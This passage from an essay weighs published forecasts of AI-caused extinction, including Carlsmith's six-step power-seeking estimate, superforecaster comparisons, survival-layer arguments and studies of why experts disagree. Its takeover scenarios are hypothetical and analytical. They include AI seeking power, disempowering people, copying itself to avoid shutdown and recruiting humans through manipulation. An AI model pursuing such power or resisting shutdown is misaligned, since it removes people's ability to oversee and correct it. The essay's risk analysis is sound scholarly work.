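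The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the superforecasters' and experts' predictions on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. This removes one reason for preferring the superforecasters' low figure, but gives no reason to prefer the experts' higher one.

Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, both groups raised their forecasts of how much AI would change society by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). This matters for the older extinction forecasts because the 2022 superforecasters more than quadrupled theirs when they assumed that AI would reach human level, or transform the economy, by 2070.

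The Forecasting Research Institute's newest forecasts date from May and June 2026 and concern a smaller disaster. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The table shows the median expert's answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
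|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid case, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, which is close to what the extinction scenario assumes. An answer of ten per cent is frightening, but a catastrophe that just met the definition would leave more than seven billion survivors. The forecasters disagreed about whether even a catastrophe of that size would happen. Some expected smaller accidents to alarm governments into acting first.

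Users of the prediction website Metaculus forecast the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in a later revision, puts their average in March 2026 at 5 per cent, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. People try hard to predict elections because a wrong forecast would embarrass them. That incentive is weaker for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to criticise a forecaster who wrongly predicted survival.

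Hardly any of these surveys and forecasts are specifically about an AI that decides to end humanity and gets people to do it. A question about extinction from AI also covers terrorists using a chatbot, a war between two countries' automated weapons, and factories that overheat the planet. None of the published questions separates plots that need people's help from those that use robots. Even if the figures are trustworthy, they can only set an upper limit on the chance of this scenario.

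### Building an estimate from steps

One way to get closer to a particular scenario is to estimate its parts. Joe Carlsmith did this in 2021 for the danger of AI systems that seek power, in the report that became *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He named six things that would all have to happen by 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

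0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He therefore put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind at about 5 per cent. A year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent (*Power-seeking AI and existential risk*).

The company Good Judgment later put the same six questions to superforecasters. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith compared their answers from May 2023 with his own.

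| What has to happen by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| Unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
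| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six, multiplied** | **5%** | **0.2%** |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about whether people would build dangerous systems, but much more optimistic about what would happen next. If they had shared his probabilities for the trillion dollars of damage and for disempowerment, the product of their probabilities would have been 4.3 per cent, almost the same as his. So nearly all of the difference between their results comes from their views on whether people would stop an AI that had started to seek power.

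As Carlsmith noted, the last row before the total is partly an ethical question. Two people can expect the same future under machine rule and disagree about whether it is a catastrophe. His calculation also covers only disempowerment, so the chance of extinction would be lower, and the chance of an AI using people to cause it lower still.

#### Why multiplying can mislead

When the superforecasters estimated the whole chain directly, they gave 1 per cent, five times the product of their estimates for the separate steps. Part of the gap may arise because multiplying a group's medians does not give the median of its members' products. The gap also fits a long-standing criticism of multiplying such estimates, known as the "multiple-stage fallacy".

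One reason for the complaint is that the steps usually depend on one another, as the seven steps of the extinction scenario do. Seven steps with a 50 per cent chance each seem to give less than 1 per cent. Suppose, though, that we do not know which of two worlds we live in. In the first, AI is very hard to control and each step has a 90 per cent chance. In the second, control is easy and each step has a 10 per cent chance. If the two worlds are equally likely, every step taken alone still has a 50 per cent chance, but the chance of all seven is

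0.5 × 0.9⁷ + 0.5 × 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.24

or about 24 per cent, thirty times as much. The figures are invented for illustration.

A careful forecaster can avoid this mistake by assuming at each step that all the earlier ones have come true, but this is hard by the sixth or seventh step, when they have to imagine a world they think will never exist. People also dislike giving extreme answers. Saying 90 per cent when the evidence supports 99 per cent is a small error at one step, but repeating it over ten steps lowers the result from about 90 per cent to about 35.

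Forecasters should still split claims into steps, however. In a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that the worry about splitting was real but pointed out that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to be true. A forecaster who gives a single number for "AI kills everyone" may overlook a requirement such as keeping the power stations running. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer steps, which is a sensible check because if a person's estimates with three steps and with seven are far apart, at least one of them is wrong.

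Nate Soares, who reviewed the report and put the risk above 77 per cent, objected that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. If ten successive generations of AI each had a 95 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all ten were safe would be only 60 per cent. This reasoning assumes that one unsafe system would be enough to end humanity, and the superforecasters clearly thought it would not.

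### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, asked what would have to be true for humanity to come through. They described four possibilities, which they treated as successive layers of protection:

- scientific obstacles prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI
- humanity bans the research
- powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us
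- people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance of working, the result is 66 per cent, and if each has a 90 per cent chance, it is 0.01 per cent. Because the chances of failure are multiplied, disagreements about each layer produce proportionally much larger disagreements about the total.

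The three philosophers use this to challenge optimists. Suppose you are 80 per cent sure that extremely powerful AI will never arrive. To keep the total risk below 5 per cent, you must also be more than 75 per cent sure that good goals or good oversight would save us if it did. They think each layer faces serious difficulties. A ban, for example, would have to hold for a very long time even though every country would gain by breaking it.

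This exercise is useful for people who have only looked for flaws in stories of doom, because they have to defend a story of their own. But the method still multiplies probabilities, so the answer depends on how many items are on the list. If we add a fifth layer with a 50 per cent chance, for instance that a hostile AI would remain dependent on human workers, the 6 per cent falls to 3 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues mention that there could be more survival stories but leave it to the reader to add them.

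The result also covers much more than extinction. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as destroyed if its population falls drastically for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. They also consider a period of a few thousand years. When a critic argued that they had not shown why powerful AI would enter a destructive conflict with people, they replied partly that even rare dangers have time to occur over such a long period. That is a reasonable reply, but it means that their 6 per cent cannot support a warning like Coxon's about the end of the decade.

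### Where the two sides part

Experts may disagree this much partly because they don't know each other's arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers some support for this, since it found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people who know the arguments also disagree.

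*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a study for which the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, in the spring of 2023. The participants read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks, and each side learned to summarise the other's case well. Over that time, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent among the concerned participants and rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent among the sceptics.

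The organisers also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being switched off. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides. Even alarming incidents like those of July 2026 are therefore unlikely to settle the argument.

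The two sides were surprisingly close over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. They disagreed mainly about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult for it, and how well society would respond. The first three correspond to steps of the scenario (capability, goals and means). The fourth affects nearly every step, and is also the point on which the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith.

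These disagreements stemmed from different starting points. The sceptics began from the view that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought a poor way to predict anything. Thorstad's complaint about arguments that slide from a modest claim to a bold one belongs to the same sceptical tradition.

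Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar result from a very different source. They used several AI models to extract arguments from long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared more than 7,000 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk to find the root of each disagreement. On average, 40 per cent of the roots concerned cause and effect, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent present facts and only 11 per cent values.

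One of their examples pairs Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, as they have with other technologies. Yampolskiy answers that extinction allows no second chance, so a control system would have to work perfectly forever.

LeCun expects that an AI trying to manipulate someone would first have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which would be at least as clever and would block the attempt like a spam filter. This could work well against recruitment by threats or false arguments, but less well against an offer of a courier job that pays properly and looks ordinary, because neither the assistant nor its owner would see anything to object to. The argument also assumes that the assistant is loyal, which people on the other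 side doubt.

Yampolskiy demands too much in the opposite direction. Nobody can guarantee that any complex machine will stay safe forever, but people might still lower the risk enough to survive for a very long time.

Koçak and colleagues studied what guests said on one podcast and did not judge whether the arguments were sound. The guests may have had reasons they did not share. Still, the study's result matches that of the eight-week debate, in which participants had plenty of time to bring up their values. This is mildly encouraging, because research can help settle disagreements about causes in a way it cannot settle disagreements about values.

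### How much weight to give the experts

No one has, or ever could have, a track record of predicting human extinction. Forecasters who do well on questions about next year may or may not do well on questions about 2100. An expert's opinion is still useful on the steps of the scenario where the expert has knowledge that other people lack.

People at the leading AI companies have seen models that the public has not, and they know how unreliable the training methods are. Axios therefore calls it reckless not to take their warnings seriously, but admits that outsiders cannot check warnings so vague. Their views deserve a lot of weight on how capable AI systems will soon be and whether developers can control the systems' goals, but much less on whether a disease could reach every island or how long a power grid would run without its engineers. Marcus and Marshall have made this criticism, and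 the researchers at RAND are better sources than Hubinger on the last two questions.

Some selection bias is also unavoidable. People who find the danger convincing go to work on it, and those who find it silly study something else, so a group that knows the arguments well tends to contain more believers than the arguments alone would produce. The reverse bias affects people who have never looked into the subject, so neither group's median is a neutral starting point.

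The spread of opinion is therefore more informative than any single figure. Informed people who had listened to one another for weeks still gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than a hundred, so near-certainty in either direction is hard to justify. The sceptics in the 2023 debate did not find their low figures reassuring, and one wrote that for them "a 1% risk is a high risk". Even their median of 0.12 per cent would mean an expected loss of nearly ten million lives if such a catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive.
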